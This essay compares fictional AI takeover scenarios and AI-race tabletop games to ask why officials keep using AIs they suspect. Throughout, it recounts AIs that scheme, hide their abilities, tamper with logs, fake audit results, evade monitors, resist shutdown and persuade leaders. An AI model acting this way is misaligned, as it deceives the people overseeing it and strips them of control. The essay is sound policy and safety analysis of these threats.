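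Another participant, Tom Davidson, suggested a way to catch an AI that was neglecting humanity's defences. OpenBrain could ask both the AI and human experts to list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the AI left out a good idea that the experts included, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything, because experts disagree about what belongs on such a list, and the AI could run many impressive projects while leaving out the few that threatened it. He compared this with OpenAI, which in his view neglects reforms that would limit its own power, and whose neglect causes little alarm. But he accepted that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain already distrusted Agent-5.

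How much Buterin's remedy helps depends on why people gave in. If an AI has persuaded officials to lower *p* from 30 percent to 5, a loyal adviser might bring them back to 30. They would then pause if *R* were 10, but not if it were 40. So if the persuasion reading is right, his objection is serious, and better advice might have changed the story.

If the race reading is right, a loyal adviser would achieve less. In October it would have to tell the committee, truthfully, that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind. It could still point out that the government has other ways to protect the lead, which would lower *R*. But in the slowdown ending, the President gets honest advice from Safer-3, including the option of a deal, and chooses to race anyway. Motivated reasoning would also be a problem, because an official who can consult several AIs can choose to believe the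 most reassuring one.

Even if persuasion is why humans give in, a defensive adviser would be a limited remedy, because Agent-5 also controls the evidence. The adviser could notice flattery or a one-sided argument, but Agent-5's fake interpretability tool would fool it too, unless the adviser had its own access to the model and enough skill to understand what it found there.

Besides persuasion defences, Buterin supports slowing down AI development, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He thinks the belief that America must race to beat China is more dangerous if one dominant AI is a source of risk. He worries most that military projects will win an exemption from such treaties, and in AI 2027 Agent-5 gets its weapons from the armed forces.

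### Remedies, and what the authors now propose

Verified slowdowns lower *R*, because a country loses less by pausing when its rival pauses too. Independent evidence and limits on AI advisers keep *p* accurate. In the overdetermined case, neither remedy is enough alone. If an AI has brought *p* down to 5 percent, a treaty that cuts *R* from 40 to 10 doesn't change the outcome. Nor does independent evidence that restores *p* to 30 percent if *R* stays at 40.

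*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a verified deal between America and China, mainly targets the race. The deal would delay superintelligence by ten years. Kokotajlo lists four principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*: buy time by banning rapid, AI-driven leaps in AI research; publish what happens in research data centres; let many companies and countries reach similar levels; and make progress reversible, so nobody gains by breaking the deal. If the deal collapsed, the countries would destroy the computing power they had built since it began. Each government would still regulate its own companies, but the others could see what it was doing.

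Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the same obstacle as the October briefing, the fear that slowing down unilaterally would give China the lead. The proposed solution is a deal that is safe to sign even if the other side tries to cheat. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to monitored data centres, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

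Kokotajlo has since come to think that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, the committee in AI 2027 overestimates how much ground America would lose to China by slowing down alone, and part of the race pressure it feels comes from that mistake.

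Under a treaty, the plan's transparency would help each side catch cheating. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals makes everyone less safe, but the teams in that model have no agreement to enforce. The paper also notes that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Transparency works against evidence control and motivated reasoning at the company too. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should disclose everything but the model weights, so that outsiders could "check the AI company's homework". OpenBrain has no such check until it brings in outsiders in the slowdown ending.

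Persuasion gets less attention in the plan, but some measures address it. AIs from other companies and countries would watch each AI and report anything suspicious to humans, and researchers would test whether the AIs could manipulate people well enough to escape their data centres. In the mid-2030s, development would pause once AIs were about as good as the top human experts in nearly every profession. These AIs could persuade people about as well as the best salespeople and lobbyists, but would not be superpersuasive.

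AI 2027 illustrates a weakness in this arrangement. In the story, DeepCent-2, a rival's AI, makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning the humans. Plan A tries to prevent this by keeping the AIs weaker and their reasoning readable. It also gives AI advisers an important political role. The project hopes that voters and politicians will use trustworthy AI forecasters, which could convince them that its policies will work. Honest forecasters would be a great help, but the habit of relying on them would be just as useful to a dishonest AI.

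Kokotajlo expects that if Plan A fails, the most likely reason will be that regulators approve dangerous AIs because they mistakenly believe they are safe. He thinks this is most likely early on, before the regulators have gained experience and the science has improved. So even with the race under control, he worries most about people getting *p* wrong. This counts against reading him as concerned only with race pressure, but it doesn't show that he fears superpersuasion, since inexperienced regulators could make this mistake without any AI persuading them.

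His second worry is that the deal breaks down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a new race would be much faster and more dangerous, because the world would have far more computing power. Forethought reasons that if extinction is already 99 percent likely without a deal, a faster race can't make things much worse, but if the risk is only 10 percent, a failed deal could raise it dramatically. The promise to destroy new computing power is meant to prevent that faster race, but it works only if both governments keep it during a crisis.

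Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a stricter treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. This would protect officials from persuasion better than Plan A, because they would not spend years taking advice from AIs as capable as the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten argues against waiting too long because agreements rarely last. The nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and a hidden project using the untraced 1.5 percent of chips might gain a decisive advantage after a little more than a decade.

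Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Even if governments do, he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

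## The same decision in other takeover stories

Since late 2023, other writers have put people in much the same position as *AI 2027*'s Oversight Committee, but they divide the blame between humans and AI differently. In one story, nobody gets a usable warning. In another, the American President shuts Agent-4 down even though doing so may lose him the race.

### Doubts that lose to competition

The earliest of these stories, *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (Mukobi, 2023), is told as a briefing in the first days of 2025. A Doctor Browning explains to the head of a week-old federal institute how an AI called ALICE escaped from Google DeepMind, recounting events from the year before. Mukobi used the names of real companies and people and expected most of his guesses to be wrong.

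In the story, OpenAI and DeepMind learn in January 2024 how to turn language models into agents that pursue goals. Safety researchers worry that the new method brings back old dangers, and at first they win some concessions. The companies keep the models off the open internet, avoid some obviously harmful training tasks, and announce nothing. In June, OpenAI sets its model to work on AI research. The safety faction tries to stop this and loses to "the corporate interests". By then each company probably knows that its competitors are building similar agents. Many safety researchers resign, while others stay because they hope OpenAI will win the race and use its lead to align the first human-level AI.

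Nobody in the story reports suspicious behavior by the model, so the company's leaders have only their employees' arguments, which are weaker evidence than OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*. The researchers who stay show how race pressure can affect people who fully accept the danger. They conclude that they had better build the technology first, so more evidence of danger might only have made them more eager to win.

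No AI argues for any of this. People build ALICE for their own reasons, and persuasion later helps it escape and find followers. In December it gets out by deceiving Google employees and exploiting unknown software flaws. Hundreds of DeepMind's staff then sign a statement of regret and ask other companies to pause. Some members of the public join cults that worship a "digital god", and the briefing breaks off when ALICE calls the President with demands.

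In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, also blames competition. In his story, an AI called U3 automates research at the company that made it. People worry about its goals and about reasoning they cannot read, but they largely ignore these worries because of competition between countries and between companies. U3 pretends to cooperate while it develops its own goals and secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure. Later it uses fabricated intelligence to start a war.

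In *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about the story, the host says these people have an eerie feeling that U3's descendants might be less docile. But competition at home and abroad "leaves little time to catch one's breath", and everyone races ahead.

This differs from the effect in *AI 2027*'s October vote, where the committee at least weighs the danger of Agent-4 against the drawbacks of a pause. People who never stop to take stock don't make that comparison. A compulsory review of a few weeks might help them a lot by making them look at the evidence. It would help less with a committee that had already looked and was more afraid of China than of the AI.

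The war comes after U3 has taken control of its makers' infrastructure, so the fabricated intelligence cannot explain why they kept using U3. The intelligence plays a role closer to that of Agent-5's warning to the generals in *AI 2027*.

Clymer told his interviewer that he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 40 percent. The story is roughly how he imagines it would happen if progress were very fast, though the podcast's host calls it a nightmare scenario, not the one Clymer thinks most likely. He wrote it because he thinks people don't believe in a takeover until they can picture it, so he had a reason to choose vivid events. But ignored doubts are not especially vivid, which suggests that he included them because he found them plausible.

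### When the alarm never sounds

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares almost entirely leave out the argument over evidence. The middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues against building superintelligence, is a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable and leaves it to work on hard mathematical problems overnight, running on 200,000 chips for 16 hours.

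Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape and has checked its methods on earlier models. But within about an hour, Sable's thinking changes so much that the monitors no longer detect thoughts of escape. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version, quotes the book: "The clever trick that should have raised an alarm fails to fire."

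Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers the next day. While it solves the problems, it repeats certain thoughts so that the training will strengthen them in all its future copies. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, but doesn't because that would attract too much attention. In the morning the engineers see good results and train Sable on them, unknowingly building in its plan. Days later the company releases Sable to corporate customers.

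Nobody at Galvanic has to set aside doubts about what Sable did that night. A committee with nothing to gain from the release would have seen the same good results and the same alarm that had not gone off. Yet in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Galvanic "keeps going despite the warning signs" and call this moment, in a sense, the point of no return.

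The two accounts are compatible if the warnings are older and more general. The book mentions that AI models were thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and that the industry carried on. Galvanic uses a new training method, so it does not know beforehand what Sable will be able to do. Galvanic therefore has reason to worry about building Sable, but no evidence of the plan that Sable makes overnight.

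The race helps explain why a company would take that risk. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, another page on the site, Yudkowsky and Soares write that real executives argue "Better me than them!" and take only the precautions that do not slow them down. They think the most reckless companies would be worse than Galvanic, and that one such company is enough to cause the disaster even if three others hold back. Race pressure could therefore explain why Galvanic built Sable, but not why the engineers trusted it on the morning after the run.

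Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic fairly careful so that readers would not attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies. They did not make it more careful, partly because the AI that finally escaped would have had to be smarter, which would have made the story harder to write. They say a sufficiently paranoid company might try a few clever fixes but would give up if it still saw warning signs, instead of trying more ideas until the signs stopped appearing. OpenBrain does not meet this standard in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

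After its release, Sable steals a copy of itself and runs it on 2,000 chips outside Galvanic's control. It also breaks into the company, replaces a smaller model called Sable-mini with a version of its own design, and alters the logs. Once the public has Sable-mini, its copies befriend lonely people, run scams, earn money as freelancers and influence lobbyists. These tactics need great patience and attention, but many are familiar from ordinary fraud and bribery.

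Sable then worries that other companies will build AIs that compete with it. It gets a specialised AI to design a virus that causes a mild cold and, about a month later, up to 12 types of cancer. The authorities arrest a San Francisco researcher, who says he was trying to make a beneficial virus that his AI had suggested. In the logs, the AI repeatedly warns him against it. If Sable forged these logs, as it had altered Galvanic's, then the researcher's account was a real clue, which investigators lost because Sable controlled the evidence.

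Existing drugs treat only eight of the cancers and are in short supply. Sable-mini can suggest a cure for one patient after studying their genome for an hour, so people devote every available chip to running it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead, and so many jobs are unfilled that people no longer resist automation.

Sable doesn't need to persuade anyone to keep Sable-mini running. Even a health minister who discovered during the plague that it was misaligned might leave it on, because switching it off would mean letting patients die. In the earlier decision model, concealment keeps the estimated chance of misalignment low, as persuasion would, and the plague makes a pause very damaging, as the race does in *AI 2027*. Concealment and manufactured dependence can therefore have the same effects as persuasion and race pressure.

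They do it at different times, though. By the time the world depends on Sable-mini, Sable has already escaped, and turning off the public copies would not remove the hidden one. Galvanic could have prevented this by deciding differently, and concealment was the main reason it didn't.

The book does not present the details of Sable's story as a forecast. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, also on the book's website, explains that the aim was an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". The story could have had Sable go straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. According to SuperSummary, the book offers only the ending as a real prediction. The lack of a scene in which Sable wins over a committee is therefore poor evidence that, in the book's view, Sable could not have done so.

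In the video version, Sable thinks in ordinary text, runs as many separate copies, and retrains itself directly. AI in Context made some of these changes to keep the story simple and others to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be enough for a takeover. The changes give humans a somewhat better chance of catching Sable, because people can read its thoughts if they look in time.

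### Four deaths and a shutdown order

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, public evidence of harm changes the politics. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each about a month behind. In May and June 2027, executives disagree about whether to sell their newest agents. Some want more time to fix faults and would rather use the computing power for research. Others argue that the first company to market will win the revenue and investment they need to keep growing. The companies decide to sell.

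A hospital network then asks NeuroMorph's agent, Neuro-2, to update the software in its automated medication dispensers. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check. Weeks later, when the system is busy, extra doses get through and four intensive care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the records that Neuro-2 removed the check knowing an overdose was possible and did not tell the engineers.

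Neuro-2 was not plotting against anyone. Training had rewarded it for speed and never exposed it to the conditions that caused the overdose. But the case gives the public identifiable victims and a record of what the AI knew, neither of which OpenBrain's probe readings could provide.

Protests break out in several states, and NeuroMorph takes Neuro-2 off the market immediately. The White House assigns more federal staff to oversee the leading AI companies. Congress requires those companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for security testing and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 percent.

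One reader of the scenario found this reaction far too strong. The reader guessed that an AI would have to accidentally kill about 10,000 people to shift policy that much, and that even then the new policy would probably be bad. But in the scenario, the four deaths follow months of public anger about unemployment and suicides linked to AI, which makes the reaction easier to believe than an outcry over one accident.

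NeuroMorph, the company responsible for the deaths, soon takes another risk. Its safety team learns that the company's models seemed to cheat less mainly because their cheating had become harder to see. The company retrains its next model, Neuro-3, and the training appears to work, though nobody can rule out subtler misalignment. NeuroMorph uses the model internally anyway, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead and there is "no time for paranoia". NeuroMorph gives in to race pressure here, but the rival it fears is another American company, and no AI has argued for the decision.

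Commercial incentives sometimes favor caution. Earlier in the year, Elaris tries letting its model reason in a form that people cannot read, and finds that this makes bad behavior harder to catch. It holds back for some months because it values its reputation for reliability. But it still feels pressure from competitors, and by August it can no longer ignore the lost speed. It adopts the method after NeuroMorph's research helps it avoid the earlier problems.

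When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the government demands better evidence. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. For a week, isolated copies of each AI search the other's memories, set it real tasks and look for signs of deception. They run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Agent-4's tampering leaves the results ambiguous, but the experts also report that if either model is scheming, more training will probably not change its goals. The developers would then have to shut it down and train a new one by other methods.

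The official report's conclusion that a little more safety training would not work rules out the compromise that OpenBrain's chief executive proposes in *AI 2027*. The President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4, and lets Elaris keep using Elara-3 under strict controls. The United States also begins to consider a joint pause with China and funds technology to verify one.

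By early November, China has taken the lead for the first time, partly because of the shutdown order but mostly because of the secret theft of Agent-4. The President then says there is no more time for deliberation, merges most of OpenBrain's computing power into Elaris, and relies on Elara-3. The evidence for trusting Elara-3 is improving, but race pressure still hurries him. He is lucky that it is aligned.

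The President's choice shows that the AI Futures Project does not think race pressure is irresistible, but it is hard to say what led to it. The scenario differs from *AI 2027* in the ways mentioned earlier, such as having a second strong American AI. By the time the President decides, people have also died and that second AI has examined Agent-4. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier. Its author believes that the hospital deaths prepared the public and the government to react more strongly to the memo. Kokotajlo finds the later events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and suggests that the United States might simply have kept racing and won.

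### What an AI can talk people into

DeepCent's leaders also have to decide what to do about Agent-4, and they get worse advice. Their own model, Deep-1, already runs most of the company's research. When hackers bring back the stolen copy of Agent-4, the humans hand it to Deep-1, which they warn about American tricks. Deep-1 gets around the company's monitoring and secretly allies with Agent-4.

After the American shutdown, Chinese researchers ask Deep-1 to help interpret the published test results. Deep-1 subtly leads them to question whether the tests were valid. Most of the experts remain uncertain but lean towards the view that Agent-4 is, if anything, more deeply aligned than Elara-3, and that the Americans turned Agent-4 off because it would not serve their ambitions. Chinese leaders like this explanation because they already believed that America wanted to dominate the world.

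The listeners are persuaded in large part by their own wishes. Deep-1 only needs to give them a respectable reason to doubt an ambiguous report, which is how motivated reasoning usually works. Agent-4's general method is described in similar terms, as exploiting "humans' motivated reasoning" to get many people to deny or ignore the truth.

But DeepCent freezes Agent-4. Its leaders still worry that the model could sabotage them, and Deep-1 has learned enough from Agent-4 that they can manage without it. They rename Deep-1 to Deep-2 and continue. So the misleading advice changes what the experts believe but not what the company does about Agent-4. The advice may matter more for Deep-2, because a committee that accepted the American findings might have asked whether its own adviser had the same fault.

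The freeze also comes too late, because Agent-4 copies itself to data centres around the world before DeepCent finishes shutting it down. On 5 November it publishes its weights on every platform it can reach, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. Then it writes to political leaders in several dozen countries.

Agent-4's message is skilled persuasion that does not ask for blind faith. It says that America shut Agent-4 down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. Agent-4 admits that the leaders are right not to trust it completely, but says they should trust the United States even less. It argues that America has more computing power for AI training than the rest of the world combined, and within a year could build a superintelligence that would let it rule everyone else. Agent-4 offers to help them catch up and put pressure on America to stop. It says they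 can watch everything it does and unplug it whenever they like, and warns that if they decline, countries that accept will leave them behind. It also mentions personal and political gain to leaders who might be tempted.

The letter's claim about American motives is false, but the gap in computing power and the prospect of being left behind are real. Agent-4 creates a race between the countries it writes to, because each has a reason to accept if the others might. It also admits a weakness its readers would have noticed anyway, which makes the rest of the letter easier to believe.

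The United States responds with a threat and a rival offer. Governments that host Agent-4 will face trade restrictions and the expulsion of their diplomats. Those that refuse it can share 15 percent of America's AI computing power and adapt Elara-3 to their own needs if they let American inspectors check their large data centres. Close allies also get votes on some of the Oversight Committee's most important decisions. All the closest allies accept. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, think the offer would leave them dependent on the United States, so they refuse it and start using Agent-4 for minor tasks.

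They have clear warnings, since the American findings are public and Agent-4 itself has told them to be wary. But unlike the governments that shut Agent-4 down, they have no strong AI of their own. Agent-4 makes the same comparison when it plans its appeal, noting that America and China had less to lose by giving it up. This suggests that an independent substitute AI protects a country better than scepticism does, although the substitute has to be trustworthy, and China's is Agent-4's ally.

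Small tasks then lead to larger ones. Agent-4 makes its abilities available to hackers, terrorists and other criminals, and some governments use it for police work and cyberdefence, where it quickly reduces crime. Like Sable, it relieves a problem it helped to cause. Together with Deep-2, it also spreads anti-American stories through thousands of disguised online accounts. As the danger of war grows, many countries let it control the targeting systems of drones and cruise missiles, and it hacks into other countries' weapons.

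None of this gives the AIs control. They put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. In December, Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America does not stop developing AI. American leaders have just regained a narrow lead and want to ignore the threats. Elara-3 persuades them not to by pointing out that the AIs behind the threats do not fear retaliation as human leaders would, and that America is well placed to make a deal.

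The AI persuasion that matters most in this story works against race pressure. In *AI 2027*, the President races despite Safer-3's honest advice, but here the leaders follow a clear recommendation during a crisis. The nuclear threats must have helped, though the scene suggests that persuasive ability can also be useful when officials are about to make a mistake.

Humanity still loses a great deal under the agreement. The AIs secretly divide up space, with Deep-2 getting half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments they advise only about the arms control treaty. Those governments accept a new AI to enforce the treaty because they misunderstand the AI's purpose and see few alternatives to war. In 2028, the shutdown of data centres damages the economy and some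 people want to leave the treaty, but all the AIs advise them to keep to it. Since the trusted and treacherous advisers give the same advice, comparing it would not reveal which are treacherous.

### A persuader with a human master

An AI can mislead the people who are supposed to control it without being misaligned. In Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), written with help from the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's AIs serve its chief executive. The story assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check those goals. It also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its leader wants power. The project's team put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator in this way at 2 to 20 percent, if the AIs themselves do not take over.

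In July 2027, the chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. He asks whether it could make the company's other AIs secretly loyal to him, and he grows more convinced as they discuss the plan.

In August he needs extra permissions and certain monitors switched off. He tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating insider threats, which sounds reasonable because the company has recently found Chinese spies. Security is weak because OpenBrain worried that improving it would slow progress. In Washington, he holds off demands for oversight by talking about the race with China. By the time the government sets up its Oversight Committee, the loyalties are already in Agent-4.

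The officials who listen to him really do fear China, but he uses that fear mainly to protect himself. Someone reading the record of those briefings would see the race pressure and might miss that he was persuading them. Because he is an ordinary human executive, the scene also shows that the argument can work with little rhetorical skill.

Agent-4 uses its superhuman skill later, when several committee members consider seizing more power for themselves. It talks them out of it by pointing out the risks and exaggerating them, and they settle for the control they believe they have. An able lawyer could probably do the same, since the plan is already dangerous and Agent-4 only has to make it sound worse.

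In early 2028 the heads of rival companies suspect that Agent-5 has hidden loyalties, and the government allows their AIs to audit it. Agent-5 passes by recognising the tests, disguising its inner workings and hacking the equipment. The rivals, who really are envious, still do not believe the results, but to the government their suspicions look like conspiracy theories and envy. Kastner writes that "in any case" it is "unthinkable" not to use the most powerful AI in such a tight race with China.

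Those words make this the clearest overdetermined decision in any of the stories, because either the clean tests or the race would have been enough for the government to keep Agent-5 running. Charm plays no part in the decision. Agent-5 uses its social skills afterwards, when it writes the chief executive's speeches, favors him on social media and quietly sabotages his rivals, until he is more powerful than the President.

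The chief executive also takes a gamble that he may not recognise. As *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* points out, an AI that serves him and one that is using him would look basically the same from the outside. He cannot inspect its goals any better than the committee can. His confidence grew during the talks with Agent-3, but it would also have grown if Agent-3 had been manipulating him. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, he would have given it power mainly because he wanted power himself.

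Kastner thinks an appropriately concerned government could prevent such a plot, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment. The measures include early transparency, oversight that covers everyone at the company and that insiders cannot switch off, and no private AI that will do whatever it is asked. These measures deal with access and evidence, and would work even if committee members were still as easy to persuade.

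### How the stories compare

Agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks. The two follow-up scenarios came out of the same training programme, with help from the *AI 2027* team, and they reuse that story's characters. Mukobi and Clymer posted their stories on LessWrong, where the *AI 2027* team also discusses its work. All of these writers also needed humans to fail somewhere, because otherwise their stories would have had no takeover attempt.

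The timing of AI influence is more informative, because the plots did not require that timing. In most of these stories, people build or keep the AI because of competition, profit or good test results, and the AI uses persuasion afterwards to escape, gather support or keep what it has. The main exceptions are the countries that adopt Agent-4, where the AI's appeal comes before people decide.

| Decision | Who decides | Warning | Reason for the decision | What the AI does to influence it |
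|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Agent-4 (*AI 2027*) | Oversight Committee | Circumstantial evidence of scheming | Weak evidence and fear of China | Hides its lies |
| Use the model for AI research (ALICE) | OpenAI's leaders | Objections from safety staff | Commercial interests and competition | Nothing shown |
| Keep using U3 | People at its company | Unreadable reasoning, doubts about its goals | Competition between companies and countries | Appears cooperative |
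| Release Sable | Galvanic | General signs from earlier models | Good results and a silent alarm | Conceals its plan and abilities |
| Devote all chips to Sable-mini | People fighting the plague | A suspect says his AI suggested the virus | Patients need its cures | Causes the plague |
| Use Neuro-3 internally | NeuroMorph's leaders | Four deaths and hidden cheating by earlier models | OpenBrain's growing lead | Nothing shown |
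| Shut down Agent-4 | The US President | Leaked memo and ambiguous tests | Probably misaligned | Tampers with logs and accuses its examiner |
| Freeze Agent-4, keep Deep-2 | DeepCent | American test report | Fear of sabotage, and Deep-2 can replace Agent-4 | Deep-1 casts doubt on the report |
| Adopt Agent-4 | More than a dozen governments | American test report and sanctions | Fear of dependence on America | Appeals to leaders and spreads propaganda |
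| Keep Agent-5 (chief executive story) | The US government | Rivals suspect hidden loyalties | Clean tests and the race with China | Fakes the test results |

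## Tabletop exercises and persuasion experiments

Players in a tabletop exercise make their own choices, unlike characters in a story, but within rules that someone else wrote. These games provide some evidence on whether the people in charge would keep racing without an AI persuading them to. Experiments with real AI systems provide somewhat better evidence on how persuasive an AI can be.

### The exercise behind AI 2027

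The exercise takes about four hours and needs 8 to 14 players. In the version the AI Futures Project describes on its website, play begins in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen its weights. The designers start there because they consider it the last point in the scenario that is close to a robust prediction. After that point, they expect governments to consider extreme moves.

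*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that starts in January 2028 instead. Players take the parts of the US government, the leading company's management and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each player is supposed to act as their character realistically would. A turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months. The facilitator plays the rest of the world and settles disputed actions, rolling dice when the result is uncertain.

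Dice also determine the AI's goals. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. His roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

Once the AIs in the game outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and speed up AI research 100-fold, the players must assume a level of persuasiveness for them. The facilitator who wrote the LessWrong post on persuasive AIs thinks most players set this too low. If so, the games understate what AIs could talk people into. But a group that set it higher would see more persuasion for that reason alone, so the exercise can't measure how persuasive such AIs would be. It is more useful for seeing what people do once they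 have made an assumption.

The AI Futures Project describes the results but gives no counts. Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take power, and the AI may turn out aligned or misaligned. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war. These descriptions show that the players did not all follow the plot of *AI 2027*, but they don't show how often players kept using an AI they had reason to suspect, or why.

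One player gave a more specific account of two later games. In the first, the American leadership was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's leaders had those qualities, but the American government and companies behaved roughly as players expect them to, and the AIs won easily. China could be ahead in safety and put all its resources into catching up in computing power, but it had nothing to offer the Americans, who were in the lead and did not care about the risk of takeover.

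The contrast fits the race reading well, since the outcome seemed to depend on whether the leading country was willing to stop. But two games are very few, and the AI's goals vary from game to game, so the humans may also have been luckier in the first game.

The same player came away more worried about persuasion. The player thought AIs could take over through persuasion quite early, when they were very good at it but not yet superhuman, because by then everyone with any influence needed an AI adviser. In the games, the AIs exploited every conflict between humans. Persuasion could make a fairly obedient AI dangerous if people under its influence rewrote its rules to reflect its values. But the player was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games.

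### Forty-three games without an AI player

The game Intelligence Rising comes closer to removing persuasion altogether, because nobody plays an AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, usually from the United States and China. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort among technologies, and they may keep either choice secret. The most advanced technology in the game is an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys one, a dice roll normally helps determine whether it is safe.

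For the study, the three facilitators reviewed their records and separately wrote down what they had learned. They then sorted these lessons into themes in a session led by a colleague who had not run any of the games.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many players knew about AI safety, and those playing companies had often spent earlier turns telling governments how important it was. They cut corners as the end approached, and some signed a treaty and broke it in secret.

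If 40 independent teams had faced this choice and all had gone ahead, the true rate of delay would probably be below about 7 percent, because a 7 percent rate would produce no delays only about 5 percent of the time. The actual games were not independent, since the same few people ran them under much the same rules. The calculation therefore describes behavior in Intelligence Rising and can't be applied to governments. Still, the result is very consistent for a game in which no AI can persuade, flatter or deceive anyone.

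Players were more willing to stop earlier in development. In some games they paused before building the most advanced AI, which gave them time to check its safety, and those games often went better, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic". This difference suggests that the pressure to continue is strongest when the technology is nearly finished, which is when OpenBrain's safety team asks for its pause.

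Agreements were rare and often failed. After a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity did not. Stronger verification made cheating harder. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. In those games the leader's fear of its rival was reasonable, but racing had helped make the rival dangerous.

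When all research in the game was public, a race between the companies almost always developed. The AI Futures Project's own remedy, Plan A, would also make all AI research public, so it depends on its other rules to keep openness from causing a race.

### What the players bring with them

Most groups arranged their own game, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who was an expert in AI development or governance, or was training to work in these fields. Players tended to be young, educated, affluent, and European or North American, so they were poor stand-ins for Chinese leaders. As a group, they were probably more worried about AI than real officials are, so ignorance of the danger is less likely to explain their failure to delay.

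On the other hand, players might gamble with humanity more readily than real leaders, who would have to live with the result. The game also stops after a few hours, so a team that waits on the last turn never sees the benefit.

The designers' beliefs are harder to correct for. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions, and wrote the study. They filled in their standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so part of the evidence comes from memory. They acknowledge that they may have steered the stories. A player who had tried both the AI Futures Project's exercise and another game complained that neither could respond faithfully to creative strategies, because everything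 depended on the facilitator's quick decisions.

RAND, an American research institute, runs games in which policymakers, researchers and people from industry spend two hours advising on a crisis and do not compete to win. Girven counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at most mental work.

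*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for the government's support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about the threat to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, and would have bypassed normal government procedures to get it.

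So the same news pushed some people into racing but not others, depending on what they believed about safety and the value of being first. The members of the Oversight Committee similarly divide almost evenly over the same briefing. RAND's players also worried that they could not tell whether the technical claims they heard were true. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report from the series, on a scenario called Robot Insurgency, lists rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats among the players' main priorities, along with a response plan made before the crisis. Players who give independent analysis such priority seem to understand the danger of evidence control, even when no AI is lying to them.

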